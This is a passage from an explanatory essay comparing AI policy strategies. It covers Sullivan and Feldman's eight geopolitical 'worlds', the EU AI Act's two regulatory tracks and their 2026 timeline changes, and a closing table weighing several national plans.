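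The approach does best in the middle of the range, which is what Jackson designed it for. If accidents are rare, the country will have more protection than it needed. If one system can cause an irreversible catastrophe, recovering quickly from smaller incidents isn't enough. Jackson also deliberately leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed within a country, so a national gain could hide large losses for some of its people. His recommendations reach many of the actors that Plan A leaves out, including individuals, firms, infrastructure operators and local governments. Most of these measures would be easy to change as people learned how common and severe the accidents were.

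### Eight possible worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, Foreign Affairs, January 2026) describes eight futures, compared with two in OpenAI's statement. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the government.

The eight worlds come from three questions with two possible answers each. AI may become a superintelligence that improves itself, or it may remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stalls for a while and systems are brilliant at some tasks but poor at others. Catching up with a breakthrough may be hard or easy. China may race to the frontier, or it may concentrate on adopting and copying existing technology.

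| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reach the frontier first and secure it |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a large lead responsibly |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Keep up while strengthening defences |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to prepare |
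| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and speed up adoption |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems quickly |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make allied systems the world's default |

Worlds 1 and 7 call for almost opposite policies. Sullivan and Feldman say that in World 1 the government might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, exceptional secrecy and emergency powers over industry. It would tighten chip export controls as far as it could enforce them and protect model parameters from theft. It would also try to work with China to manage the risk of losing control of AI, perhaps through a fragile agreement on mutual restraint. In World 7, secrecy would achieve little because rivals could soon copy everything. The government might do better to publish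 or widely license safe versions of important systems and help finance data centres abroad. Export controls would be less useful and could even slow the spread of American technology.

Sullivan and Feldman's argument for open release requires both bounded AI and easy copying. In World 5, which differs from World 1 only in that AI is bounded, they still recommend export controls and protected models, though not emergency spending. Controls lose much of their value in World 7, where AI is also bounded but copying is easy. In World 3, where copying is easy but AI becomes superintelligent, they want international cooperation to keep the technology from terrorists and reckless states. Legislators who disagree about open-weight models may therefore be disagreeing about how easily AI can be copied, even if they think their dispute is about superintelligence.

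Sullivan and Feldman tell officials to choose the most likely world as a base case and test every policy against it. Officials should then hedge against the most dangerous worlds, favouring policies that work in several of them or that a government can reverse. Intelligence agencies would watch the pace of research, the speed of copying and the level of Chinese investment, and the government would keep a plan ready for each world.

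The strategy depends mostly on its hedge, because the base case will usually be wrong. If an official is 60 percent confident in each of three answers and treats them as independent, the most likely of the eight possible worlds has a probability of only 22 percent. Keeping a plan ready for each world would take a great deal of staff time, and the essay offers no rule for how much to prepare for the other seven.

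The answers also depend on American policy. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence, which would end World 2. They also accept that export controls can make catching up harder. An American Manhattan Project might persuade Beijing to race, so a government preparing for World 1 could help bring it about. The simple harm table for the three policy packages also has the weakness of treating the future as something that policy doesn't affect.

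Another problem is their definition of success, which is to preserve American advantages over China while managing the risks of AI. Their worlds therefore differ by who leads and for how long. They consider separately whether a superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous only later, if one appears to be within reach. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not in a race, and anyone who shares even part of that fear would want to include the question from the beginning. A planner in Brazil or India would also need different worlds, since neither country decides whether to lead the race.

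### The two tracks of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only strategy in this comparison that is already law. A European Parliament timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), describes how the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities.

Despite their name, the EU's rules for general-purpose models mainly serve the superintelligence view. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

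The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to the general-purpose-technology view. They cover uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education and law enforcement, and require risk management, good data and human oversight. Both suppliers and deployers have duties, and a company that repurposes somebody else's model for a high-risk use takes on the supplier's obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The Act therefore places duties on organisations throughout the supply chain, from frontier developers to a bank that uses AI to assess borrowers.

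Some parts of the Act can be changed without a new law. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can raise or lower this figure, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or reach, which will matter more as algorithms improve. It can amend the list of high-risk uses in a similar way, within limits set by the Act.

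The EU needed new legislation to change the AI Act's dates. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main high-risk rules by 16 months but left the duties unchanged. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Part of the Act | View it mainly serves | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | Superintelligence | Since August 2025, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
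| Telling people when they are dealing with AI | General-purpose technology | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in the eight listed areas | General-purpose technology | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws | General-purpose technology | From August 2028 |

Europe can therefore already enforce the rules that matter most if superintelligence is near, but must wait to enforce many of those that matter most if AI spreads slowly. According to Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the official reasons for the delay were simpler rules, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. Nothing suggests that legislators were betting on superintelligence. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. Besides moving the dates, however, the changes simplified duties for smaller organisations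 and widened restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

A 16-month delay is tolerable if AI spreads over decades and regulators use the delay to train inspectors and finish technical standards. It is harder to justify to job applicants whom a faulty system rejects in the meantime. The delay may also leave regulators with rules designed for older products, because the time horizon of the best models would grow sixteenfold over those 16 months at its recent pace.

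The track for advanced models has a different weakness, which is that its duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market. A developer that uses a system only for its own research and sells nothing based on it in Europe may largely escape them. On the superintelligence view, this period of internal use could be the most dangerous. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. Europe can fine a company or keep its product off the market, but it can't easily stop research in California or Shenzhen.

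The EU's two-track approach does not depend entirely on one forecast. If superintelligence never arrives, the rules for high-risk uses remain useful, and the other track burdens relatively few developers. If it does arrive, the EU at least has an office with expertise and legal powers. But covering both possibilities makes the law complicated, and each track is weaker than committed supporters of the corresponding view would want.

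### What most of the strategies leave out

The planners say much more about what governments should do than about when they should stop. Sullivan and Feldman name signals for intelligence agencies to watch, but give no values at which a policy should change. Plan A makes further progress depend on solving alignment, which tests safety but wouldn't show that the fear of an intelligence explosion was mistaken. The EU sets a precise threshold for computing power, but computing power can rise just as quickly whether AI turns out to be a superintelligence or a general-purpose technology. The US government had no published threshold when it restricted models in June 2026. The strategies need triggers for tightening policies and for abandoning them.

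Existing strategies cover money in less detail than policy. A government might agree with every recommendation in the eight-worlds essay and still not know whether to assign a tenth of its staff or half to preparing for the less likely worlds. The more geopolitical plans also focus on the US and Chinese governments, so someone using them to decide whom to fund would need to add employers, software maintainers and sector regulators.

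In the table, the judgements about failure, evidence and reversibility follow from applying the checklist, and the planners themselves might dispute some of them.

| Strategy | View and actors it relies on | If the assumption is wrong | Evidence that should change it | Can anyone undo it? | Step that needs most work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Superintelligence; the US and Chinese governments, chip makers | High cost and lost investment | AI does most research but progress doesn't accelerate | Partly, by design | Preparing for no deal, and deciding when to end one |
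| Ding's diffusion strategy | General-purpose technology; employers, schools, government | Little protection from a decisive lead or loss of control | A small research lead keeps growing | Training, yes; dependence on AI, less easily | Protection against fast self-improvement |
| Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout | Several futures, if states can survive a rival's breakthrough; defence officials, infrastructure operators | Resilience only postpones defeat | AI weapons outpace every defence | Mostly, except an arms race | Controlling a country's own AI |
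| Jackson's AI Pentathlon | Frequent but survivable accidents; firms and all levels of government | Too much protection, or too little against catastrophe | Incidents prove rare, or impossible to contain | Mostly | Deciding who bears the losses |
| Mazarr and Agachi's archetypes | Several futures; mainly the US government | Depends on the archetype | Depends on the archetype | No-regret steps, mostly | Choosing between archetypes |
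| Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds | A base case with hedges; mainly the US government | The hedges have to work | Changes in progress, copying or Chinese strategy | Depends on the policy | Setting triggers and dividing resources |
| EU AI Act | Both views, on separate tracks; the Commission, developers, deployers | One track still helps | Incidents, or capable models below the threshold | Yes, though new dates need legislation | Covering internal research |
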